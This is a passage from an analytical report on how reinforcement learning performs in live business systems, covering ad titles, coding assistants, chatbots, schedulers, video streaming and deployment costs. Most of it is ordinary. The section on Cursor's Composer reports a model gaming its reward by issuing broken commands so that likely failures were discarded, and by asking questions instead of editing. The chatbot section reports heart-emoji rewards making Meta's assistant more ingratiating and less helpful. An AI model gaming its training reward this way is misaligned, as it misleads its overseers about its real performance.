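| Supervised training on each product's most-clicked title | +0.92% |
| Standard DPO | +3.48% |
| DPO that gives more weight to large and repeatable wins | +4.76% |

The supervised model learned from the same click data as the DPO models, so comparing them comes close to isolating the effect of the training method. Standard DPO drew about 2.5% more clicks than the supervised model, and Alibaba's version drew 3.8% more. Chen and colleagues give no margin of error.

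After launch to all traffic, the gain over human titles was 1.11% in clicks and 1.02% in advertising revenue per thousand views. A business with €1 billion of such revenue would earn about €10 million more. The gain in clicks was less than a quarter of that in the test. Interference may explain part of the drop, since improved titles could win clicks from other ads during the test, but can't do so in the same way when every title is improved.

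Alibaba's Qwen unit tested RL on the follow-up questions that an AI assistant suggests to its users. In *Generative Query Suggestion via Intent Coverage and Query-Level Credit Assignment*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned users to five versions for a week. Supervised training raised clicks by 27% over a model that only had instructions. Adding RL brought the gain to between 35% and 48%, depending on the method. The best RL version beat the supervised one by 16.7%, a statistically significant difference.

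On this one feature, RL supplied about 21 of the 48 points and supervised training the other 27. The split favours RL somewhat, because part of its reward came from a model that predicts clicks, while the supervised version learned from 15,000 curated examples. The financial value is also unclear, because each click on a suggested question means the company must compute another answer, which costs money and pays off only if it keeps the user coming back.

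RL doesn't always help. In a customer-support system described in *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (2026), a supervised model predicted the right next action 76.0% of the time. Two kinds of preference training, one of them DPO, lowered this to 70.0% and 68.7%.

### Coding assistants

Code editors have an unusually quick source of reward, because programmers accept or reject each suggestion within seconds. Cursor Tab, the online bandit mentioned at the start of the report, handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain its reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion is worth

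$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

so the model should make a suggestion only when p is above 25%.

The RL-trained model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and users accepted a 28% larger share of them. GitHub publishes similar figures for a rival product, Copilot's next edit suggestions. GitHub first trained that model on recorded editing sessions, then used RL with a large language model as the judge. Multiplying the two changes gives the approximate change in accepted suggestions:

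| Release | Suggestions shown | Share accepted | Accepted suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab, RL version | −21% | +28% | +1% |
| GitHub, April | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
| GitHub, May | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0% |
| GitHub, November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4% |

Except in GitHub's April release, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before and saw far fewer bad ones. If Cursor's old model made 1,000 suggestions and users accepted 250, the new one would make 790 and users would accept 253. They would reject 537 instead of 750. If each rejection wastes two seconds, the new model would save a programmer about seven minutes.

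Neither company gives a revenue figure or shows that RL caused the change. GitHub altered the data, instructions and model design along with the training, and doesn't link RL to a particular release. Its November model also succeeded after nearly thirty candidates had failed, so the winner's curse may have inflated its results. Cursor's engineers could instead have trained a separate supervised model to predict acceptance and hide weak suggestions. They call that approach viable but don't report comparing it with RL.

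The share of suggestions that programmers accept is also a poor guide to value. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that trying to raise this share can favour many short, simple suggestions. GitHub now also counts the characters that programmers accept and keep.

Cursor has since applied live learning to Composer, its model for longer tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle of about five hours in which the company collects users' reactions, updates the model, checks it for regressions and releases it. In A/B tests on Composer 1.5, the share of the model's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Responses also came 10.3% faster, which may have pleased users by itself. The engineers don't report the tests' sample size, duration or margin of error.

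The model also learned to exploit the reward. Cursor had been discarding attempts that contained a broken command, so the model learned to issue one on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Engineers had to change the reward both times.

### Chatbots and the heart button

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a live test Meta ran on three versions of its Meta AI chatbot that differed only in their reward. All three were trained with RL for helpfulness and safety, and two were also rewarded for answers likely to get a heart emoji from the user. Compared with the version without this extra reward, users gave 9.7% more hearts when its weight was small and 28% more when the weight was three times as large.

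About 0.1% of messages get a heart, so a 28% rise means 128 hearts per 100,000 messages instead of 100. Han and colleagues chose hearts because users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to return in the second week. A rise of ten percentage points in the share of hearts was associated with 8% higher odds of returning. Even if hearts caused people to return, the 28% gain would raise those odds by only about 0.02%, assuming the share is counted per message.

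But the training also lowered the chatbot's scores for helpfulness and safety and made its tone bubblier. Heavy training to earn hearts could make it end conversations with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

### Companies that train their own models

Some companies use RL to replace a model they would otherwise pay another developer to use. Cursor says Composer 2 costs less to run than leading developers charge for comparable models. But those prices include the developers' profit margin, so Cursor would save something by running any good model itself. SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Bloomberg, attributes part of the low cost to training on code alone.

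*Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5, the next version, came third on several independent coding benchmarks, behind Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. It was cheaper to use than nearly all comparable models. RL presumably helped it perform that well, but so did a strong free starting model and the extra pretraining.

*A Better Spur Should Start From Each Objective* (2026) reports a two-week A/B test on 10% of an online shopping service's traffic. A fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters raised the value of sales from users' clicks by 5.07% (95% interval: 3.2% to 6.9%) compared with DeepSeek-V3, a model many times its size. The small model was probably also cheaper to run. But the test didn't include a supervised version of the small model, so it can't show how much the final tuning method contributed.

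*Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports a larger trial of Javo, a sales chatbot made by Tannenbaum's own company. Between May and September 2026, software randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors on 100 websites to Javo, a chatbot running GPT-5.2, or no chatbot. Revenue per visitor was 10.0% higher with Javo than with no chatbot. Among visitors who used the chat, purchases and other conversions were 21.6% higher with Javo than with GPT-5.2.

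The 10.0% includes the value of having any chatbot at all. The comparison with GPT-5.2 is closer to a test of the training's effect, because both chatbots had the same interface and instructions. But Javo was trained on both 1.65 million supervised examples and 190,000 preference pairs, and Tannenbaum tested the supervised-only version in offline benchmarks, not on the live sites.

A seller's own trial calls for more caution than an independent one, but a randomised trial with a published uncertainty interval is much better evidence than a customer story. Cursor's and GitHub's posts are weaker evidence than such a trial but stronger than a customer story, because they report A/B tests or changes in use without enough detail for a reader to check them.

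### What does the RL stage cost?

Computing for the RL stage can be cheap. One RL run for Meta's 70-billion-parameter chatbot took 256 high-end chips one to two days, which would cost about €15,000 to €31,000 at an assumed €2.50 per chip-hour. Javo's supervised and preference training together took 2,240 chip-hours, or about €5,600 at the same price.

The cost of a single training run understates the total cost, because teams rarely succeed on the first attempt. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) trained a model to manage a simulated store. The main run cost $605.82, while the wider campaign cost about $6,500, more than ten times as much. GitHub trains dozens of candidate models a month and discards most of them.

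These figures also leave out the cost of staff, collecting feedback and building practice tasks. Cursor reports the growth in its artificial tasks but not their cost. If a company needed 10,000 tasks and paid €300 to build and check each one, the tasks would cost €3 million, about a hundred times the highest cost estimate for one of Meta's chatbot runs.

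## Why do laboratory gains shrink in live use?

RL systems usually gain less with real customers and machines than in simulators and replays of past data. Laboratory results often overstate the gain because researchers compared the system with a weak baseline or used a simulator that left out something important. The gain shrinks further when companies limit what a live system may do.

Several systems described earlier have both kinds of figure:

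| System | Measure | Simulator, replay or forecast | Live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's search bidder, ten ads | Purchases per unit of cost | +98.74% | +35.04% |
| Amazon's ordering policy | Reward, close to gross profit | +17.8% | +3.5% and +2.7% |
| YouTube's video encoder | Bits saved | 6.28% | 4% |
| Meta's bid controller | Main performance metric | More than +0.5% | +0.17% |
| Kuaishou's OneRec, a change of training method | Predicted reward, then app time | +5.61% | +0.04% |
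| Nasdaq's order type | Fill rate | +20.3% | +20% |
| JD's snack orders | Holding cost | −6.96% | About −15% |
| DiDi's GenMatch, one city | Gross merchandise value | +0.55% | +4.89% |

In the first four rows, the live gain was about 15% to 64% of the laboratory gain. In the last three, it equaled or exceeded the prediction. Nasdaq's and JD's live figures come from weak comparisons, but DiDi's comes from a switchback test and is better evidence that a replay can also underestimate the live gain.

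Gains can shrink again between a live pilot and a full launch. Alibaba's ordering system cut turnover time by 9.53 days in its hand-picked pilot but only about one day across all imported products.

### Weak comparison systems

A percentage gain depends as much on the old system as on the new one. The most thorough check of this comes from service orchestration, which means automatically deciding how many copies of a program to run in a data centre, where to put them and which job goes next. Researchers have published RL orchestrators for more than ten years, often with large gains in simulators, but companies still rely on hand-tuned rules. The usual explanation is that learned controllers cope badly with real conditions such as late measurements and sudden changes in demand.

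Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *Incentives and Evidence in Learned Service Orchestration*, tested that explanation on three influential systems. DeepRM divides computing resources among jobs, and Decima schedules data-processing jobs made of dependent steps. The third, by Rossi and colleagues, adds and removes copies of a program as demand changes. The researchers registered nine predictions before the tests. They expected each system to do worse than a conventional rival under each of three conditions: late measurements, a few extremely long jobs, and small deliberate errors in its inputs.

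Seven of the nine predictions failed, but this is weaker evidence for RL than it seems, because in several cases the competing method had failed or the test had put it at a disadvantage.

When measurements were ten seconds old, the Rossi system cost 965 units less than its simulator's built-in threshold rule, which adds copies of the program when it looks busy and removes them when it looks idle. Because the rule acted on old readings, it swung between the minimum and maximum number of copies, and the load repeatedly reached about three times what the running copies could handle.

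Operators use more careful controllers. Kubernetes, the most widely deployed orchestrator, has an autoscaler that ignores small deviations from its target and waits five minutes before removing copies. Khilji and colleagues built an equivalent and reran the test with everything else unchanged. The learned system's advantage fell from 965 units to 23:

| Condition | Advantage over the bundled rule | Advantage over the Kubernetes-style controller |
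|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | −85.8 | −31.6 |
| Measurements ten seconds late | +965.1 | +23.0 |
| A few very long jobs | −106.0 | −52.4 |
| Errors in the learner's inputs | −91.0 | −36.8 |

A negative number means the conventional controller was cheaper. The two predictions that came true are in the last two rows of the middle column, but the bundled rule was already winning without any disturbance. Rossi and colleagues had published comparisons only with fixed settings and other learned versions. Even the 23 units depend on how the Kubernetes-style controller is configured. Khilji and colleagues tried eight configurations, and the controller won in five, even with late measurements.

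Decima's developers reported a 21% improvement over tuned conventional schedulers on a cluster of 25 machines. The released code includes a simulator but not the cluster set-up, and it omits one of the strongest competing schedulers. When Khilji and colleagues trained Decima for the full published budget, it finished jobs 3.0% faster than the best conventional scheduler in the released evaluation. The 21% figure may still be right, but outsiders can't check it from the released code.

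Khilji and colleagues also wrote a scheduler that they expected to be stronger than the bundled one. It was probably weaker, because Decima beat it by wider margins under all three disturbances. Decima's lead also depended on the size of the delay. It won easily at the main setting, but at a quarter of that delay the bundled scheduler won 24 of 30 runs.

The design of the DeepRM test inflated DeepRM's lead over a rival scheduler. The rival received information late, so it often chose a job it could no longer start, and it did nothing in 68.6% of steps. Handling those cases differently cut DeepRM's lead by 63%.

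Khilji and colleagues conclude that the published comparisons can't show whether RL beats the controllers companies run. They blame incentives, because reviewers reward gains over whichever rival is easiest to set up. They don't conclude that RL fails at orchestration, or that it copes well with late data. Their own evidence is also limited, because they ran every test in a simulator and two of the three systems come from overlapping research teams.

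Inventory research shows that RL can have little room to improve on strong existing methods. According to Rawat, Gijsbrechts and colleagues (2022) tried deep RL on classic inventory problems such as choosing between two suppliers or running warehouses that supply one another. It matched good rules of thumb on some, but only after extensive tuning, and policies designed for a specific problem often beat it.

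Uneven tuning alone can create a false gain if researchers adjust their own method many times and leave the competing method at its default settings. In Alibaba's experiments, one standard RL algorithm needed 32 attempts at its settings before it beat the method Amazon uses, or seven with the base-stock formula built in. Khilji and colleagues cite a review of recommender research in which most published neural methods performed worse than older ones once the reviewers had tuned the older ones properly.

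### Simulators that leave out what matters

Video streaming has the best record of one idea moving from the laboratory to live use. A streaming service splits each video into chunks a few seconds long and stores each chunk in several sizes. The player chooses the size of the next chunk, and larger ones look better but take longer to download.

Suppose a video player has 8 seconds of video buffered and downloads a 4-second chunk of 3 megabytes at half a megabyte per second. The download takes 6 seconds, which leaves 8 − 6 + 4 = 6 seconds buffered. If the connection then halves in speed, another 3-megabyte chunk takes 12 seconds, and the video stalls for 6 of them. A 1-megabyte version would have arrived in 4 seconds. Each choice changes how much risk the player can take next, so the problem is sequential.

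Pensieve, a system from MIT, learned these choices with RL. Its reward rose with the bitrate (the amount of data per second of video) and fell with stalls and sudden changes in bitrate. It trained in a simulator that replayed recorded network speeds and could simulate 100 hours of downloads in 10 minutes. *Neural Adaptive Video Streaming with Pensieve* (Mao, Netravali and Alizadeh, 2017) reports that the system beat the best existing method by 12% to 25% on a combined measure of viewers' experience, in replays and on real networks.

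Researchers at Stanford then built Puffer, a public website that streams live television and assigns each visit at random to one of several methods, without telling the viewer which. The main trial ran for about eight months of 2019 and covered 637,189 streams, or 13.1 years of viewing. Yan, Ayers and colleagues (2020), in *Learning in situ*, report these results:

| Method | How it chooses the next chunk | Time stalled | Picture quality (SSIM) |
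|---|---|---|---|
| BBA | Larger chunks when more video is waiting | 0.19% | 16.56 dB |
| MPC-HM | Plans ahead from recent download speeds | 0.22% | 16.61 dB |
| RobustMPC-HM | The same, with cautious speed estimates | 0.12% | 16.01 dB |
| Pensieve | RL policy trained in a simulator | 0.17% | 16.26 dB |
| Fugu | Plans ahead from a learned forecast of download times | 0.13% | 16.64 dB |

Pensieve stalled slightly less than BBA, a simple rule from 2014, but had worse picture quality. The difference in stalls could be due to chance. Only 4% of streams stalled at all, and even with 2.5 years of video for each method, the margin of error on stalling was between 13% and 21%. Earlier studies had reported gains of about that size after live tests lasting hours or days, so some of those gains may have been noise.

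The simulator is a likely cause of Pensieve's disappointing result, but it is hard to say which part of the simulator is responsible. The Stanford team retrained Pensieve on network speeds recorded at Puffer and got similar results, so the original recordings weren't the whole problem. A recording shows how fast one connection was while it carried particular video chunks, and the speed might have been different with larger or smaller chunks.

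The team's own system, Fugu, gives more direct evidence. It learns to forecast through supervised learning on real downloads from Puffer. A version trained on emulated networks did far worse in live use than every other method in the trial. Supervised learning can use recorded downloads directly, but an RL system needs an environment that responds to its choices, which for most developers means a simulator.

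Changing conditions mattered much less, and training once in the right environment captured most of the benefit. *On Sample Selection for Continual Learning* (2024), which also uses Puffer, compares a version of Fugu retrained every day with a copy frozen in February 2019. Over almost three years, the retrained version had 0.17% better picture quality and spent 4.17% less time stalled.

Facebook compared a related RL system on its web video player with rules its engineers had already tuned. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Real-world Video Adaptation with Reinforcement Learning*, report a week-long A/B test with more than 30 million viewing sessions. Average bitrate rose by 1.6%, watch time rose by 0.2% and stalls fell by 0.4%, though Yan and colleagues point out that the change in stalls was within the noise.

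These percentages can't be compared directly with Pensieve's 12% to 25%, which combines several measures into one score. But the Facebook team also thought its gains looked modest, and explained that web viewers mostly have fast connections, where any sensible rule works well, while earlier studies had concentrated on mobile and unstable networks. On Facebook's slowest connections, the bitrate rose by 5.9% and stalls fell by 2.4%. Laboratory tests that cover only difficult cases will therefore overstate the average gain, even if the simulator is accurate.

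### Logs that miss the situations a new policy creates

Logged data avoids a simulator's errors, but it covers only the situations that past policies led to. In Rawat's simulated shop, described at the start of the report, off-policy evaluation gave misleading results even on a log of purely random discounts, which most people would expect to be the most reliable kind.

Customers in that shop compare each discount with the average discount so far, which changes after every customer:

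$$r_{\text{new}} = \frac{t \times r + d}{t + 1}$$

Here r is the average discount before the latest customer, t is the number of customers in that average and d is the latest discount. If nine customers got 10% off on average and the tenth pays full price, the average falls to 9%. Customers who are used to large discounts respond less to small ones, so the best of the six candidate policies is to charge full price, which keeps expectations low.

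The random discounts ranged from zero to 25%, so the average discount in the log stayed near the middle of that range. The full-price policy spends 75% of its time at average discounts lower than 99% of those in the log. A neural network trained on this log has to extrapolate to those low averages, and it undervalued the full-price policy by 0.23. The true gap between the best and worst candidates is only 0.34, so an error of that size is large enough to change their ranking.

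| Log | Correlation between estimated and true ranking | Value lost by picking the top-ranked policy |
|---|---|---|
| Random discounts | −0.04 | 0.21 |
| One past policy with some random choices | −0.33 | 0.25 |
| Seven past policies pooled | 0.70 | 0.04 |

The best policy has a value of 3.95, so a loss of 0.21 is about 5%. Choosing one of the six candidates at random would lose 0.20 on average, so the estimates from the random log were no better than chance for choosing a policy.

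The choice of estimator also mattered. On the pooled log, the reweighting method described earlier had a correlation of only 0.03 with the true ranking, while a combination of both methods reached 0.42. Rawat tested one invented market, but ByteDance had a similar result when an offline scorer gave a slightly higher score to a policy that then failed its live test. A company that has changed its pricing policy several times may therefore have more useful logs than one that ran a single clean experiment.

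### Rewards that differ from profit

A learner can improve its reward a great deal without improving the business, as OneRec's row in the first table shows.

A reward can understate an expense that matters in live use. The Rossi autoscaler's reward gives a weight of 0.90 to breaches of the service target, 0.09 to computing and 0.01 to changes in the number or size of running copies. With almost no penalty for changes, the learned system made about 1,500 in each test period, while the threshold rule made 56. When Khilji and colleagues raised the weight on changes to 0.30, the threshold rule's lead under normal conditions grew from 99 units to 487. The weights never affected which controller won, but an operator who pays for every change would have seen a much worse result from the learned system than the published score.

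Pensieve's reward used bitrate as a stand-in for picture quality, but extra data doesn't always improve the picture, because a fast-moving scene needs more data than a still one to look equally good. In the Stanford trial, Pensieve ranked second of the five methods on bitrate but fourth on picture quality. The comparison was somewhat unfair to Pensieve, because the other four methods had data on the picture quality of each available chunk and Pensieve didn't.

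Facebook's engineers didn't know in advance how many seconds of stalling a sharper picture was worth, so they used an automated search to try different reward weights, starting with 64 random combinations. For each combination, they trained a policy in the simulator and measured its picture quality and stalls. Within three rounds, the search found weights that produced policies better than the old rules on both measures. The search makes the reward fit the company's goals better, but it still depends on the simulator to evaluate the weights.

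### Narrow control and safety limits

A policy in a simulator can try anything, while a live policy usually controls one setting within a fixed range. Suppose a retailer's simulator predicts that raising prices by 30% would increase profit by 20%, and that profit follows a parabola that peaks there. If managers allow price changes of only up to 5%, the system can go a sixth of the way to the peak. That captures 1 − (5/6)² ≈ 31% of the predicted gain, raising profit by about 6%. If the system controls products that earn a tenth of the company's profit, total profit rises by about 0.6%.

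The same limits reduce what the company can lose if the simulator is wrong, which is why Meta accepted them for its bidder.

Companies also give up some performance so that staff can understand the system. Facebook didn't deploy its neural network. Its engineers noticed that the network's choices followed nearly straight lines, so they replaced it with a formula:

$$\text{intended chunk size} = a \times \text{predicted speed} + b \times \text{video waiting} + c$$

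The player picks the largest version below the intended size. In simulation, video stalled 0.8% more with the formula than with the network, twice the 0.4% reduction in the live test. Engineers could now read and check the policy. They also tried training such a formula with RL from the start, but it did worse than the old rules.

The Facebook system used the same information as the rules it replaced, which limited how much it could improve on them. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that for a simple rule with a few settings, an automated search over those settings is currently more practical than RL. They expect RL to help more when it can use information that engineers can't easily write into a rule, such as the viewer's region or the content of the video.

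### When a 0.2% live gain is worth more than a 20% benchmark gain

Benchmarks measure a new system's gain against a rival that the company may not use. Suppose the new system scores 120 and the standard rival scores 100. Switching would gain the company 0.8% if its current system scores 119, but lose 1.6% if it scores 122. A live test measures the gain over the current system, including the effects of real customers' reactions and the company's safety limits.

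The value of a small gain also depends on the size of the business. A company with €1 billion in yearly revenue that keeps 30% of each extra euro earns €600,000 more a year from a 0.2% rise in revenue, while cutting a €1 million computing bill by 20% saves €200,000. Large platforms therefore pursue small improvements. Facebook's 0.2% improvement was in watch time, not revenue, but the engineers point out that at the company's scale even a fraction of a percent less stalling would save years of waiting every day.

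At a company with €10 million in revenue, a 0.2% rise brings in only €6,000 of profit, and the company would probably have too few customers to detect it.

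## What do published success reports leave out?

Published reports usually leave out the projects that failed, other changes made alongside RL, the running costs and what happened to the system later. In the few live tests that come close to isolating the effect of multi-step RL, it beat simpler methods. But most of the gains are so small that only a large business could recover the cost.

### The projects nobody writes up

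Suppose 100 companies try RL, and its true effect on their revenue averages zero, with a standard deviation of one percentage point. If only the companies that gain more than 1% publish, about 16 papers appear, with an average gain of 1.5%. Every paper would be accurate, and repeating the tests would confirm the results. A company that reads them and tries RL should still expect to gain nothing on average.

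Nobody seems to have measured how many RL projects reach production. *A survey study of success factors in data science projects* (2022) repeats a widely quoted figure from the news site VentureBeat that 87% of data science projects never reach production, but this figure covers data science in general. Anyscale, which sells software for running machine learning, cites a 2019 survey by the publisher O'Reilly in which 22% of more than 1,300 respondents were beginning to use RL. Those respondents may have been building prototypes, so the survey doesn't give a success rate either.

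Even ordinary attempts to improve a live product often fail. *AgentX* (2026), which describes an automated system for improving recommenders, reports that most production experiments don't lead to a launch. Typical reasons include a gain too small to be significant and harm to another metric the company protects.

LinkedIn published one of the few failure counts for RL. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Notifications* describes 128 policies trained on the same simulated data, differing only in settings such as the learning rate and network size. Just 38 of them beat the policy that had collected the data, so a team that trained one policy with plausible settings would probably have ended up with a worse policy than the one it already had.

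Researchers sometimes publish negative results from logged data. *Towards Validating Long-Term User Feedbacks in Interactive Recommendation Systems* (2023) tested RL recommenders on public collections of customer reviews. Total reward gradually fell as the discount factor rose from 0 to 0.99, giving future rewards more weight. The likely explanation is that one recommendation in these datasets hardly affects later reviews, so planning ahead only adds noise. The result doesn't show whether planning helps with live customers, but it casts doubt on other papers that use these datasets to show the value of planning.

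Failures of deployed RL systems mostly become public by accident. ByteDance described its rejected ad-payment policy in a paper about a successful one, and the trade press reported that JPMorgan had withdrawn its currency tool. Surveying RL practitioners would be a better way to learn about failures. *To Build or Not to Build* (2026) did this for AI in general, asking practitioners about projects they had abandoned and projects they thought should have been stopped but were not.

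RL can be a good investment even if most projects fail, but the calculation has to include the cost of the failures. Suppose one project in ten succeeds, each attempt costs $300,000 and a success earns $5 million a year. Ten attempts would cost $3 million, which the one success would earn back within a year. A paper about only the successful project would make the cost look like $300,000.

### Did RL cause the gain?

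Companies rarely change one thing at a time. *Closing the Auto-Research Loop* (2026), a paper on a search-ranking system, says the company's live test combined many changes, so nobody could measure the effect of each one. It calls this "an industry reality rather than an omission". Scarce test capacity is another reason. At Meta, Korenkevych and colleagues shared test slots with many other teams, so they tested the final bidding policy live but not its separate parts.

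The cleanest live test of planning ahead comes from YouTube. *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (Ie, Jain and colleagues, 2019) compared two ranking models with the same network design and inputs. The existing model predicted only the engagement immediately after a click, while the new one also predicted engagement over the following days. The tests of YouTube's candidate generator, described earlier, never varied how far ahead the system looked.

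People return to YouTube at irregular intervals, so the new model discounted later engagement by elapsed time:

$$\text{weight} = \gamma^{(t_2 - t_1)/c}$$

Here t₁ and t₂ are the times of two consecutive visits, and c sets the time scale. If γ is 0.9 and c is one day, engagement on a visit two hours later has a weight of 0.99, and engagement on a visit two days later has a weight of 0.81.

In a three-week live test on YouTube, users who got the long-term recommendations had significantly more engagement time per session. Ie and colleagues show the gain in a chart but don't state its size in the text. The test is good evidence that planning ahead improved engagement, but it can't show whether the improvement was worth the cost.

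LinkedIn compared RL with a supervised model that used the same information about each user. The system handles notifications that can wait, such as a colleague's work anniversary, and decides every few hours whether to send the next one. The supervised model predicted the chance of a visit with and without a notification, and sent it if

$$\frac{P(\text{visit if sent}) - P(\text{visit if not sent})}{P(\text{visit if not sent})} > \tau$$

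where τ (tau) is a threshold that engineers tuned through live tests. If a notification would raise one user's chance of visiting from 10% to 12%, the left side is 20%. If it would raise another's from 50% to 55%, it is 10%. A threshold of 15% would send only the first. The threshold is a crude way to save notifications for better moments, while RL learns from the data when waiting pays.

In a one-week comparison at LinkedIn, RL raised the number of sessions by 0.30% while sending 3.49% fewer notifications. Clicks per notification rose by 4.53%, but LinkedIn attributes that mainly to the lower volume. The RL system also used a different type of model and learned from data that included random choices, so the gains may not come from RL alone. LinkedIn acknowledges that one week is short for a system meant to improve long-term engagement.

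In ByteDance's ad-payment tests, described earlier, multi-step RL also beat a method that considered one offer at a time. That makes three wins in three tests for multi-step RL, but a company whose planner had lost to a simpler model would have had less reason to publish.

A later YouTube system shows how much of a gain can come from other parts of an RL system. In *Learned Ranking Function*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) replaced a hand-built ranking formula with a model trained on long-term user satisfaction. The first version multiplied the chance of a click by the "lift", the satisfaction expected after a click minus the satisfaction expected if the user leaves the list. This version raised the main satisfaction metric by 0.21%.

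The engineers then replaced the click prediction with one that also accounts for people giving up:

$$\text{score} = \frac{p_{\text{click}}}{p_{\text{click}} + p_{\text{leave}}} \times \text{lift}$$

Suppose video A has a 10% chance of a click, a 10% chance of making the user leave and a lift of 6. Video B has the same chance of a click, a 2% chance of making the user leave and a lift of 5. The first version ranks A first, with scores of 0.6 for A and 0.5 for B. The second version scores A at 3.0 and B at 4.2, so it ranks B first. Switching to the second version added 0.66%, three times as much as the original switch to a learned ranking. The improvement came from predicting what users do with a list, which is ordinary supervised learning.

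In another test, a team judged only on its own page would have launched the worse version. When the engineers stopped subtracting the value of leaving, satisfaction from recommendations on the page where videos play rose by 0.2%. But satisfaction across YouTube fell by 0.46%, because those recommendations were taking users away from better ones elsewhere.

A test of a bandit can be informative or nearly useless, depending on what the bandit is compared with. *Diversify and Conquer* (2023) compared a bandit that arranges a shop's home page with XGBoost, a popular supervised method, and found that the bandit got 0.24% more clicks per user. *Designing for the Next Click* (2026) compared a similar bandit with one fixed arrangement for every product category. Any method that adapted the page to the product might have beaten that arrangement, so the test is weak evidence for the bandit itself.

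When a company reports a gain from several changes launched together, another company deciding whether to hire an RL team needs to know which changes worked, because better data or a better click model might give it most of the gain for less money. The company that launched the changes can reasonably say it doesn't need to know.

### What does it cost to keep running?

Reports that mention costs usually give only some of them. *Ad-load Balancing via Off-policy Learning in a Content Marketplace* (2023) describes how the Indian social network ShareChat decides how many ads to show each of its 180 million monthly users. Each copy of the serving software had about 64 virtual processors, 240 GB of memory and graphics chips. The number of copies varied with traffic and isn't public. At an assumed $3 an hour, one machine would cost about $26,000 a year and 50 would cost $1.3 million, less than one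 cent per user.

Training can be even cheaper. According to Rawat, Alibaba's search bidder processed 200 billion simulated auctions in about two hours on 1,000 processors and 40 graphics chips. Assuming hourly prices of $0.05 per processor and $2.50 per graphics chip, that run would have cost about $300.

Staff cost far more, because they have to maintain the logs, check the safety limits and retrain the policy. Alibaba retrains its ordering policy about every six weeks. The cooling system that DeepMind and Google tested with Trane retrained daily, and YouTube's learned ranking trains continuously on the past few days of data. Rawat advises companies to put most of their implementation effort into logging, safeguards, monitoring and retraining.

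RL can also save labour, which A/B tests don't measure. LinkedIn's engineers used to spend one to three weeks tuning the threshold for each new supervised model. The RL policy needs no such tuning, which saves more time than its extra hours of training add.

The next table compares two hypothetical companies that both gain 1% in revenue, a good result by the standards of the live tests above. Each keeps 30% of the extra revenue as profit and uses 1% of its traffic for exploration, and that traffic earns 3% less. An engineer costs $300,000 a year.

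| Per year | $10 million in affected revenue | $10 billion in affected revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Extra revenue | $100,000 | $100 million |
| Profit on that revenue | $30,000 | $30 million |
| Profit lost to exploration | −$900 | −$0.9 million |
| Machines | −$20,000 | −$3 million |
| Engineers | −$900,000 (3 people) | −$6 million (20 people) |
| Result | −$890,900 | +$20.1 million |

The small company would need a gain of about 31% to break even. If three engineers are enough and machine costs grow with revenue at the large company's rate, a 1% gain covers the costs once affected revenue reaches about $345 million. A 0.2% gain, close to what Meta measured for its bidder, would require about $4.3 billion.

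This fits Rawat's finding that nearly all confirmed deployments come from a handful of very large platforms and AI laboratories. Small companies have one advantage, since their existing systems are often easier to beat. Even so, a $10 million business that gained 10% would earn $300,000 more, enough to pay for only one of the three engineers.

### Microsoft's click gains and the end of Personalizer

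A small company can avoid most of the staff cost by renting a finished system. Microsoft sold one called Azure Personalizer, a contextual bandit that ran as an online service. A website sent it a list of items and some facts about the visitor, and it returned a ranking. The website later sent back a reward, such as 1 for a click.

Microsoft had already used the approach on its own products and for one outside client, the entertainment site Complex.com. Microsoft's *Real World Reinforcement Learning* lists the results:

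| Where | Compared with | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|
| Surface website, Japan | The designers' original layout | 80% higher click rate |
| Xbox home screen | Random choice | 60% higher click rate |
| Complex.com | The editors' suggested order | 30% higher click rate |
| MSN news | Not stated | 26% higher click rate |
| Skype calls | Calls on the existing settings | 1.5% better on a measure of poor calls |

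The Xbox result comes from two weeks in November 2018, when the system chose promotions for two of the three slots at the top of the screen. A random baseline is easy to beat. If five promotions have click rates of 0.6%, 0.8%, 1.0%, 1.0% and 1.6%, choosing at random gives an average of 1.0%. Showing everyone the best promotion gives 1.6%, a gain of 60% with no personalisation and no learning beyond counting clicks.

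The Complex.com result is more persuasive because the system ran for over two years and competed with editors. But even a lasting gain in clicks might not bring in money. When the fashion retailer Zalando tested a new recommendation model that didn't use RL, engagement rose significantly, but financial measures didn't, according to *Building a Scalable, Effective, and Steerable Search and Ranking Platform* (2024).

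Microsoft stopped letting customers create new Personalizer resources on 20 September 2023 and scheduled the service to retire on 1 October 2026, according to its *Personalizer documentation*. Microsoft gives no reason in the notice. It scheduled two other ready-made AI services, Anomaly Detector and Metrics Advisor, to retire on the same day, and neither was an RL product. This suggests that the decision was about a group of products more than about RL.

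Microsoft did explain why it was closing a related product, Azure Intelligent Recommendations, which it set to retire on 31 March 2026. Its *Azure Intelligent Recommendations Retirement and Migration Plan* cites "changes in strategy and focus with the onset of the copilot era", a reference to Microsoft's AI assistants. Microsoft also told customers that it has no equivalent service. The same shift may explain the end of Personalizer, but Microsoft hasn't said so.

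The customers bore the cost of replacing the service. In *Alternative to Azure Personalizer AI service*, Thevaril asked on Microsoft's help forum what could replace it behind a website's live "Recommended articles" section. If such a section earns a small company $30,000 a year and rebuilding it takes an engineer three months ($75,000 at the salary assumed above), the replacement costs two and a half years of gains.

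### Project Bonsai

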